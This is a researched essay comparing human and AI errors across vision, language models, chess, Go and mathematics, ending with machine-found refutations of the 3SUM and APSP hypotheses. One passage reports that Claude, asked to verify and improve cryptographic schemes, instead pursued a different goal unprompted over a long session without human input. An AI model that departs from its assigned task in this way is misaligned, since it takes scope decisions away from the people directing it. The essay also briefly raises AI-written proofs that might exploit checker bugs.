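Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and found that the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between individual networks could be due to chance. Even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for kappa can be about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 items per judge and an accuracy of around 75%, so there are enough errors to compare.

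The standard networks learned from photographs that people had labelled, yet they did not simply reproduce human errors on the altered images. A label records what someone saw in a picture but not how they recognised it, so a model can learn people's answers and still make different errors from theirs on unfamiliar cases.

### Language models and people

Language models learn from people's explanations as well as their answers, so one might expect their errors to overlap more with people's. Recent comparisons find this on some tasks. For example, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make it easier or harder for both people and models. Different models also tended to fail on the same items, so a model used to check another may miss its errors.

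In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models had to inflect invented words. Both sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", on the pattern of "fungi". Only people replaced "fomputer" with "computer", made typing errors or added irrelevant words such as "yes". This roughly fits the idea that imitation keeps shared errors and loses individual ones, although models don't type and so couldn't make typing errors anyway. The hardest language was English for people but Catalan for the models.

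On other tasks, models and people make different errors. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) used an artificial language in which certain markers had to go with certain words. People quickly learned the word order but had trouble with the pairings. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but GPT-4o rejected many grammatical ones and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them.

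*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people and models had opposite strengths. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, at 76%, and most accurate on questions about images, at 84%. The 18 models were most accurate on mathematics, at 98%, and least accurate on images, at 83%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

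The same exam offers some evidence about individual errors. The models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four human raters solved and 93% of those that only three solved, so a lone rater's mistake was evidently no sign that models would find the question harder. But the result provides little evidence about shared errors, because the exam excludes every question that fewer than three raters solved, and those are the questions on which most people may have made the same mistake.

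### Shared difficulty

Even a high kappa would not prove that a model inherited its errors, because some items are hard for anyone. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a person and a model each get 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right. Neither has learned from the other, and within each half their errors are unrelated. Across the whole test, observed agreement is still 0.70 and expected agreement is 0.60, which gives a kappa of about 0.25.

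*The Shared Word* (2026) reports that people and models both did better on Dutch word puzzles when the answer was a familiar word. Familiar words appear more often in a model's training text, so the model could find them easier without having copied people's failures to find unfamiliar ones.

One way to tell whether a model shares a human blind spot or a question is merely hard is to check whether the model and people choose the same wrong answer. If the question is merely hard, their wrong answers may differ. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, made this comparison on 3,202 four-option school-type questions, each answered by at least 50 students. A random choice among the three wrong options would match the students' most common mistake a third of the time.

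| Model | Errors, choosing a letter | Matched the commonest mistake | Errors, scoring each answer's text | Matched the commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

In the first version, the model was given all four options and chose a letter. In the second, Liu and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer when given only the question. The overlap between the model's errors and the students' was well above a third in the first version and modest in the second, so some of the overlap in the first may come from comparing the options. The larger model made far fewer errors, but a slightly higher share of them matched the students' most common mistake.

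This is better evidence of human-like errors than kappa, but it does not show that the models learned the mistakes from people. A wrong option can tempt any learner, for example because it is the result of leaving out one step of a calculation. It would also help to know how often an individual student who errs picks the most common mistake. If that figure were also about 55%, the models would err much as a typical student does.

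Another control is to compare items of equal difficulty, but the measure of difficulty can bias the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but a machine's by only 14. When other researchers instead selected images at the point where a machine failed, the machine's accuracy fell much more than people's. Selecting items on which people fail can therefore make a model look less human than it is. A fairer measure of difficulty would not depend on either group's errors.

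A third control is a model trained without human data. If it makes the same mistakes as often as a model that started from human data, human data is not needed to explain them. This control is hard to build for language models, because language is human data, but it is possible in games, where programs can teach themselves.

### Changing the training

These controls can rule out some explanations, but finding the cause of an error requires changing the training. In paired training runs, researchers change only whether the model gets human data, then compare the errors. AlphaGo Zero's matches did not allow this comparison because its opponents also differed in other ways. Researchers can also vary the kind of data. Geirhos and colleagues compared the effect of changing a network's design with the effect of training on the usual photographs repainted in various artistic styles. The repainting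 makes texture a poor clue to the object.

| Test images | Kappa between two designs, same training images | Kappa between two copies of one design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges only | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

In every row, changing the images altered the errors more than changing the design did. In the 2020 study, training on repainted images also made a network's errors more like people's. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, kappa with people was 0.195 for the network that relied most on shape, compared with 0.068 for the standard ResNet-50. The repainting added no human judgements about the objects, so a network's errors can become more like people's without more human examples. Some of the rise in kappa may again reflect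 accuracy, since a network that relies on shape names the shape more often.

Removing training data is a more targeted test. If a language model predicts seven years of bad luck after someone breaks a mirror, one could retrain it without the passages that repeat the superstition. A third model, trained with the same number of unrelated passages removed instead, would show whether losing any data has a similar effect. If the error disappeared only when the superstition passages were removed, they would be the likely cause. If it remained, the model might still be learning it indirectly from other text.

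Pre-training a language model is expensive, so researchers often change only the fine-tuning that follows, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and suitable answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* which of these two stages gives a model its cognitive biases, meaning systematic departures from rational judgement.

Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual fine-tuned versions had some opposite biases. One was belief bias, the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect whether an argument seems valid. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a bias in the expected human direction, T5's version scored 0.50 and OLMo's −0.32. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own usual data and, separately, on the other's. They used three random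 seeds for each of the four combinations, for a total of twelve training runs.

One study measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version with something added that might sway it. In the anchoring test, for example, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model shows the bias if it chooses a higher share in the second version than it did in the neutral version.

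If fine-tuning created the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should resemble each other. If the biases came from pre-training, models that started from the same pretrained model should resemble each other. A silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other one.

| Grouping | Fit, one score per bias | Fit, separate scores for each scenario |
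|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Same pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The pretrained model mattered more than the fine-tuning data on both measures. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using versions that other developers had fine-tuned. But even the best scores were close to zero, so the groups overlapped heavily. Some biases also varied with the random seed, from near zero with one seed to much stronger with another.

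The experiment traces the biases to pre-training but does not show that human text caused them. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their pre-training text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. OLMo also had a negative score for belief bias, meaning that it departed from logic in the opposite direction from people despite learning from human text, so a bias that begins in pre-training is evidently not always a human one.

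### Maia

In chess, Maia offers a more direct way to measure how human a choice is. This family of networks predicts the moves of players in different rating ranges, assigning a probability to every legal move. If a policy makes a bad move that Maia assigns a 40% probability at some level, the error is a common human one, whereas a probability of 0.1% means that few people would make it.

Maia predicts human moves much better than ordinary chess programs do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. No version of Stockfish or Leela did better than that at any level. Adding a search of future moves made Maia's predictions worse, as one would expect if search corrects some human mistakes.

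For a study of errors, accuracy in predicting bad moves matters more than overall accuracy. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes a separate network that Maia's developers trained to identify blunders. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a later version of Maia that uses one network for all skill levels and takes both players' ratings into account. This version gave higher probabilities than the original Maia to the moves people played, and the improvement was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves.

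Maia, which was trained on human games, can also be compared with Leela, which is self-taught. Shoresh and Loewenstein collected 10,000 pairs of moves from positions where the two models disagreed, and checked them for habits that a book on overlooked chess moves attributes to people. Maia was more likely to capture a piece, give check or castle. Leela was more likely to move a piece along the side of the board. But Maia did not avoid moving pieces backwards, although people are thought to overlook such moves.

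The comparison suggests that imitation passes on some human habits, but not every habit that chess writers describe. The comparison measures style, not errors, because a capture can be the best move. Shoresh and Loewenstein do not say how strong a version of Leela they used here, so some of the differences could come from playing strength.

Maia's probabilities do not show whether a move is bad, so a study of errors also needs a verifier. Maia also imitates people imperfectly, and might mispredict their moves in positions they rarely reach. This problem is worse when the policy being tested learned from the same human games, because both networks could share mistakes that people don't make. Where enough people have played a position, a record of their moves is better evidence than Maia's predictions.

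### A stepwise test for a game policy

The following illustrative test uses invented results. It combines the controls above to check whether starting from human play gave a chess policy particular human errors.

1. Collect positions that many strong players have faced, using games from before players could learn from self-taught programs. Otherwise, a shared error might have passed from a program to people.
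2. Use a verifier to find positions where most of these players chose an inferior move. In endings with seven pieces or fewer, complete tables give the exact result. In other positions, a long search by a strong program unrelated to the policies would have to do. Choose the positions using half of the games and confirm the error in the other half, so that a chance run of bad moves does not count as a shared error.
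3. Match each position with one where most players chose well. The two should have similar numbers of legal moves, a tempting wrong move that costs about the same, and a best move that takes the verifier about as long to find.
4. Train two policies that are alike except that one begins by imitating human games. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare versions of about equal strength.
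5. Record how often each policy makes the common human mistake in the first set of positions and the tempting wrong move in the matched set.

With 400 positions in each set, the results might be:

| | Positions where most players err | Matched positions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with a human start | 45% | 12% |
| Policy trained from scratch | 20% | 11% |

The policy with a human start makes the common human mistake 25 percentage points more often, but is only 1 point worse on the matched positions. The 24-point difference estimates what it inherited. Random variation in which positions were chosen would typically move this estimate by about 4 points, so a gap this large would be hard to explain by luck if it also appeared with other seeds.

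If both policies made the human mistake 45% of the time, we would not need the human games to explain it. If the policy that started from human games did worse than the other by the same amount on both sets, it would probably just be the weaker player. The policy in the second row made 20% of the mistakes without ever seeing a human game.

One could then run the test with and without search. If the gap disappeared with search, the human start would have affected the policy's prior but not the moves it played. If the gap remained, one could check whether the search had explored the better move but evaluated it wrongly, or had never explored it.

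## Telling a better strategy from a new mistake in games

The chess test above depends on a verifier, and exact tables cover only small endings. When experts reject a program's move or cannot explain it, as with AlphaGo's move 37, the program's own high rating of the move proves little, because one flaw in its network could produce both the move and the rating. Researchers have four main ways to check a move, starting with the one that can prove the most:

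| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution or endgame table | Which moves win against perfect play | It covers only small or specially built positions |
| Games against independently trained opponents | The move works against players with different habits | The opponents may share a weakness |
| Much deeper search | The move survives replies that a short search missed | The search relies on the same network's judgement |
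| Later human analysis | Why the move works | Analysts may keep old habits, or repeat what the program taught them |

A complete refutation is an exception to this order. If a person can show that a move loses whatever the defence, the move is a mistake, however many programs rate it highly.

### Exact solutions

Exact solutions can expose errors that matches between programs would miss. In awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, the top programs Marvin and Softwari had a reputation for almost perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) recounts that when researchers compared the programs' moves with a complete solution of the game, Marvin chose a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

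Go is too large to solve, but some endgames split into small areas that do not affect each other. A solver can evaluate each area separately and combine the results to find a winning move. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo. They began with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game. They also used versions of the problems with clearer borders between the areas. They then had the solver play some of these out perfectly and added the position after each move. They took a last set of positions from simplified parts of one problem.

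The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a winning move:

| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with clearer borders | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo, using 500 simulations per move, then played matches against the solver. It kept its win in 90.8% of the matches that started from the perfect games and in all of those from the simplified problem. These starting positions are easier than the original problems because many have between four and ten winning moves, compared with one or two in the originals. But Go players rarely meet endgames this finely balanced, so the 9.2% of wins that KataGo lost doesn't estimate how often it would lose a winning position in an ordinary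 game.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the stronger network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one original problem with only one winning move, KataGo never rated any move's chance of winning above 40%, and after 25,600 simulations it was searching a losing move nearly exclusively. In another problem, it rated both winning and losing moves as very good. It settled on a winning move after about 1,600 simulations, then switched to a losing one when it searched further. If the network cannot distinguish winning moves from losing ones, a longer search may change the choice without improving it.

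Many of the mistakes came in positions with long corridors of similar value. KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Some of its other choices were errors only if the standard was finding the most valuable move rather than any winning move. In 125 of the positions from perfect games, one move gained more than any other. With 100 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in 97.6% of these positions but the most valuable move in only 85%. Choosing a smaller winning move is not a mistake for a program that mainly aims to win, but a student who copied KataGo to learn which endgame moves are largest would sometimes learn the wrong lesson. Even with an exact verifier, an evaluator has to decide whether to check that a move wins or that it gains the most.

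### Independent opponents

Some strategies win only against copies of the program that learned them. Suppose a chess program learns to set a trap that has one good reply, and its network undervalues that reply. The trap will keep working in self-play but fail against any opponent that finds the reply. Opponents with a different design and training are more likely to find it.

A match says little about any one move. Testing a single move takes a rollout, as in backgammon, but with several independent programs playing out the positions. Small gains take many games to detect. With n games for each move and win rates near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference between the two rates by about

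√(0.5/n)

If the new move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the comparison needs about 20,000 games with each move for that gain to be twice the typical difference due to chance.

Training programs separately does not guarantee that their mistakes are independent either. Several self-taught Go programs had the same weakness with rings of stones, so all of them could have rated a move highly that a novice would know how to punish.

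### Deeper search

KataGo's opening books for small boards show how often deeper search reverses an evaluation. To build a book, the program finds the move it rates highest in a position, then searches again with that move forbidden. The second search examines moves the program would normally neglect because their prior probability is low.

On the 7 × 7 board, the evaluations of the main lines hardly changed while the book grew fiftyfold. On the 8 × 8 board, some lines looked balanced after millions of simulations but turned out to be losses, while some moves that had looked like losses turned out to be among the best. The 9 × 9 books are less certain still. When KataGo's developers expanded them by about 70% in February 2026, several lines changed from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse.

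An evaluation that stays the same as the search grows is better evidence than a confident evaluation at one depth, but it is not proof. KataGo, for example, made persistent errors with rings of stones.

### Problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyōron

No exact solver can handle problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, which may be the hardest Go problem ever composed. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the collection in 1713 and kept it secret from all but a few students, according to the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120. The public first saw the problem in 1982, when the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki published it from a rediscovered copy.

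Black moves first, and the task is to find the result with best play by both sides. The main line builds a hanezeki, a rare and counterintuitive kind of standoff, and leads to a capturing race between two large groups. Early choices can decide the outcome a hundred moves later. For decades players believed that Black wins. Three amateurs used the professionals' analysis to work out the best line known by 2019, which won for Black by 3 points.

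Self-taught programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves. The shapes almost never occur in ordinary games, and the races leave no room for error, so KataGo's creator, David Wu, trained it on this one problem for a week. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where the project began, about 70% of the self-play games started from the problem and the rest were ordinary games. Wu also adjusted the komi, the points that White receives as compensation, to whatever KataGo currently estimated to be fair. A player then had to beat the expected score to win, so single points mattered.

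Human analysis guided KataGo's training on the problem, although Wu did not give KataGo human judgments about which moves were best or who was ahead. Only a sixth of the training games on the problem began from its first position. The rest began further along, in variations taken from human solutions and from KataGo's own early attempts. Jane Street left open whether KataGo would have explored enough without these variations.

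One of the amateurs, Thomas Redecker, had earlier found a strange move for Black called the guzumi, a Go term for a clumsy shape. The move gains almost no territory, but according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Main Line* (2022), it gives Black's large group an extra liberty in the race, because White must make a preparatory move before capturing the group. KataGo began to favour the guzumi only in roughly the last two days of the week. Redecker, writing as Cassandra, suggested in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019) that it came so late because far more was at stake elsewhere on the board. A person and a program separately finding such an ugly move is good evidence that it works, although KataGo had practised on positions from Redecker's analysis.

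Wu's account in the same discussion also shows the danger of trusting a program halfway through its training. For much of the week, KataGo's main line was a different sequence that seemed to win heavily for Black. For a time it avoided the hanezeki when playing White, and often lost by 5 to 10 points as a result. Later it found the moves that refute that sequence. Someone who had stopped the training on the fourth day might have confidently published a wrong solution.

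By the end of the week, KataGo had departed from the human main line in three places. The first new move, a threat to capture a single stone, cut Black's win from 3 points to 1. With all three new moves, KataGo evaluated the line as a White win by 2 points, or at least by 1. The margin was uncertain because KataGo could not yet play by Japanese rules, which sometimes give a result one point different from the rules it used. Redecker's group could not refute the new moves.

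A much longer run supported the new result. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i reported training KataGo on the problem for 11 months, until February 2022. Redecker looked for positions that each new version misjudged, and Friday9i added them to the training. KataGo found its best line, 205 moves long, in less than four months. That line did not change in the remaining seven months, despite several attempts to make the program explore alternatives.

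White wins this line by 1 point if White made the first move of the imaginary game that led to the position, and by 2 if Black did. The board has one more white stone than black, so if Black moved first, White must already have captured a stone, which is worth an extra point. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Black's Missing 71st Stone* (2022) argues that Dōsetsu could easily have evened up the stones but chose not to, and that White therefore moved first and wins by 1.

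They also found a limit to what KataGo had learned. They made three altered versions of the problem by changing a stone or two in one corner, then had KataGo play each version from the beginning and again from a point 76 moves later. In two of the three, White did 2 points better from the later start. A person can treat most of those 76 moves as a few fixed sequences that have nothing to do with the corner. KataGo has to work through the moves one at a time on a board it has never seen, and when it started from the beginning, it apparently could not search far enough ahead to find that its usual reply in the corner had become a mistake.

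Comparing networks offers another check. Redecker has since trained a second network by a different method, and it reaches the same result as Friday9i's, according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026). Games between the two have exposed mistakes in Redecker's network and revealed other lines that seem to lead to the same score. The networks still disagree about some moves. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026) describes a move that Redecker's network tends to play for White but Friday9i's rates as clearly good for Black. Both are KataGo networks, and Redecker helped choose practice positions for both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated programs would be.

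White probably wins, and if so, the human conclusion that Black wins by 3 points was a shared error. But nobody has proved that White wins, and the analysts call the problem only "potentially" solved because everyone may still have overlooked a crucial move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people can learn a program's strategy and use it in new positions, the strategy is probably more than a quirk of one network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this with chess strategies from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo Zero.

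They looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network without deciding in advance what the ideas would be. When the network processes a position, it produces a long list of internal numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

They favoured directions that used few of the numbers. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that matched it most strongly served as examples of it.

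Two filters removed most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it. They kept the concept if this student chose the full program's move more often in new examples. To test for novelty, they extracted the main patterns in the network's internal numbers, first for AlphaZero's games and then separately for human games. They kept a concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the patterns from human games did. A concept that passes this filter is unusual in human play, though some player may have known it.

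Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each solved so few puzzles that the fourth's gain was one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with this type of puzzle.

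A larger difficulty is that an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores show that grandmasters can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves in positions they have not seen, which suggests that the moves follow a pattern people can grasp, but they do not show that the moves are better. Most of the moves probably are better, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, but a systematic mistake could be just as teachable. An unrelated chess program could check the moves.

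### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from self-taught programs on a much larger scale. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied millions of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions and played new moves more often after such programs appeared. Greater novelty was associated with better decisions, according to the research summary in *Computers and chess masters*. Choi and colleagues estimated the improvement at about half a percentage point within a year of the first free program in 2017 and two points within two years. Younger players gained the most.

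A natural experiment suggests that Go programs, rather than other changes in professional Go, caused the improvement. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

Evidence about quality is weaker, because Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge the moves. A player who copies a program's mistakes will score well if the program used for judging makes the same mistakes. Copying is a real possibility, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues argue that players also reason better and innovate more. One could separate copying from better reasoning and innovation by looking at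 positions that no program had analysed for the players, and judging their moves with an exact solver where possible.

### Strategies that people fail to learn

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) avoided this problem by using a task in which the better strategy was known. Participants made ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, in order to reach the most valuable links. Only this strategy could earn more than 2,000 points.

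The researchers divided 1,155 participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks, while the people in that generation had time for about six networks. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves before playing alone. They knew that some players might be programs, but not which ones.

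In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with programs, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a program. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 populations, long after the programs were gone. Many players could also explain it, with about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation writing that one should accept losses, although nobody passed these notes on.

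In the other six populations, some people learned the strategy but later generations lost it. It would still have earned as many points as before, so its disappearance is evidence about how it spread, not about its quality. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better. In their simulations, programs made no lasting difference when learners chose at random whom to copy. In a game like Go, where one good move may add a single point, the benefit could be too small for players to notice.

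Success in teaching is therefore some evidence for a strategy, especially if learners can use it in new positions and win against opponents who have never seen it. Failure is much weaker evidence against a strategy, because it may depend on calculations too long for a person or on many small considerations that no short explanation covers. Schut and colleagues' filter discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn, whether or not it was sound. Husna and Müller mention chess endings with only five pieces that are far beyond even a strong self-taught program with deep search. A table gives the right move in each of these endings, even if no one can learn to find it.

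## What checked proofs show about AI mathematics

An endgame table can certify a chess move that nobody understands, but only in positions small enough to solve completely. Proof checkers can similarly certify mathematical proofs, including proofs of theorems about infinitely many cases. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step.

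If a proof checker accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, whatever experts believe. A model that formally proves a theorem mathematicians thought false has therefore found a human error, whereas a Go program that disagrees with professionals may be right or wrong.

### Reading a Lean certificate

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Could it be exploiting a bug in the checker?

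Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but somebody has to read the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a careless version stated for natural numbers is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false version. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

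Reading the statement can take a lot of work. A machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

A certificate also doesn't record where a proof's method came from. A checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't determine whether the model invented the method, found it in an old paper or received it from the person who wrote the prompt.

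### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

Two problems from computer science show how a model can overturn a belief that its training text treats as standard.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 − 2 + 9 = 0. Testing every triple of n numbers takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list, fixes one number and looks for the other two by starting from both ends. It moves the upper end down when the total is too large and the lower end up when the total is too small. This takes about n steps for each fixed number, or n² altogether.

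All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as towns joined by roads. The textbook method takes each town k in turn and checks whether going through it shortens the best known distance d between any towns i and j:

d(i, j) ← min[d(i, j), d(i, k) + d(k, j)]

There are n choices for each of the three towns, so this takes about n³ steps.

Decades of work had made both methods only slightly faster, by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers came to assume that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps or APSP in n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

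Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints notes that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote about two years earlier, which call both hypotheses "widely believed". Gasarch's reasons were weak. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and Gasarch personally thought that none existed. If most of those people tried similar methods, a thousand failed attempts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

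*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the central algorithm.

These gains are tiny. For a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the 3SUM algorithm would take about 1% fewer steps, other things being equal. Halving the steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The new algorithms also have enormous fixed overhead that makes them impractical for now. But the hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, however small.

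### How the question reached the model

Nobody had asked Claude to refute these hypotheses. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using the model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One concerned schemes that are secure only if a problem called Zero-k-Clique is hard. That problem is to find k points in a network, all linked to each other, whose link weights add up to zero.

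The employee asked Claude to verify and improve the schemes. Instead, Claude developed a faster algorithm for the problem the schemes depended on, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input along the way.

A person therefore chose the subject, but the request presupposed the human belief and the model's answer contradicted it. This is strong evidence that a model trained on human text can still overturn assumptions in that text. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody would have written a paper about any sessions in which the model accepted equally mistaken assumptions.

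### Old parts in a new arrangement

The proof turns 3SUM and APSP into a question about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let X have N rows and D columns, and let Y have D rows and N columns, with D much smaller than N. Each entry of the product XY is a sum of D terms. The task is to find N²/√D chosen entries out of all N².

| Method | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
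| Compute each chosen entry separately | N² · √D |
| Compute the whole product with Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm | Slightly more than N² |
| New algorithm | N² / D^0.063 |

Don Coppersmith's algorithm repeatedly breaks a large multiplication into smaller ones, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which produces a tree of calculations. The new algorithm follows a branch only if one of the chosen entries depends on it. This would save little if each entry depended on a separate set of branches, so most of the proof shows that the entries share enough of them.

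Researchers had already shown that a fast method for this matrix task would give a fast method for a problem called Exact Triangle, and through it for 3SUM and APSP. They had built these links, called reductions, to argue that the matrix task was hard. Once the task turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions worked as algorithms. The new method solves Exact Triangle in about n^2.9983 steps, lowering the exponent from 3 by 0.0017. The reduction from 3SUM keeps half of that saving and the reduction from APSP keeps a third, so their exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995 after rounding.

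So people had supplied nearly every part. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities, without success. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month, cites the same papers by Schönhage and Coppersmith.

To test how close people had been, Vassilevska Williams later asked two publicly available Claude models to refute a related conjecture, giving them the paper that stated it, Coppersmith's paper, and a student's unpublished 2023 notes on the approach. Both succeeded in under half an hour, but neither succeeded in three attempts without the notes. The comparison is rough because there were so few runs, but it suggests that the hard part was the idea in the notes, and that the internal model had to come up with that idea itself.

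This looks more like Abreu and colleagues' skill generalization, in which a model combines what different experts know, than like a discovery foreign to human mathematics. The human blind spot was a belief about what the available tools could do. People who had partly formed the idea tried it on a few identities and then put it aside.

Models also show signs of sharing such beliefs. When Vassilevska Williams asked the two public models whether their work now refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, both completed the argument but doubted it because the conclusion seemed too extraordinary. Anthropic reports a similar case from August 2026, when Claude was at first skeptical of its own new result about the Riemann zeta function. An inherited belief may have lowered the models' confidence in correct work, but most claims to have refuted a famous hypothesis are wrong, so some doubt was reasonable.

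Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the proof. An Anthropic model then formalised the main results in Lean, along with the earlier results they depend on, so the certificate also covers the human parts.

### Other beliefs of the same kind

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A Claude model discovered the algorithm, and it has a Lean proof. OpenAI also published a refutation.

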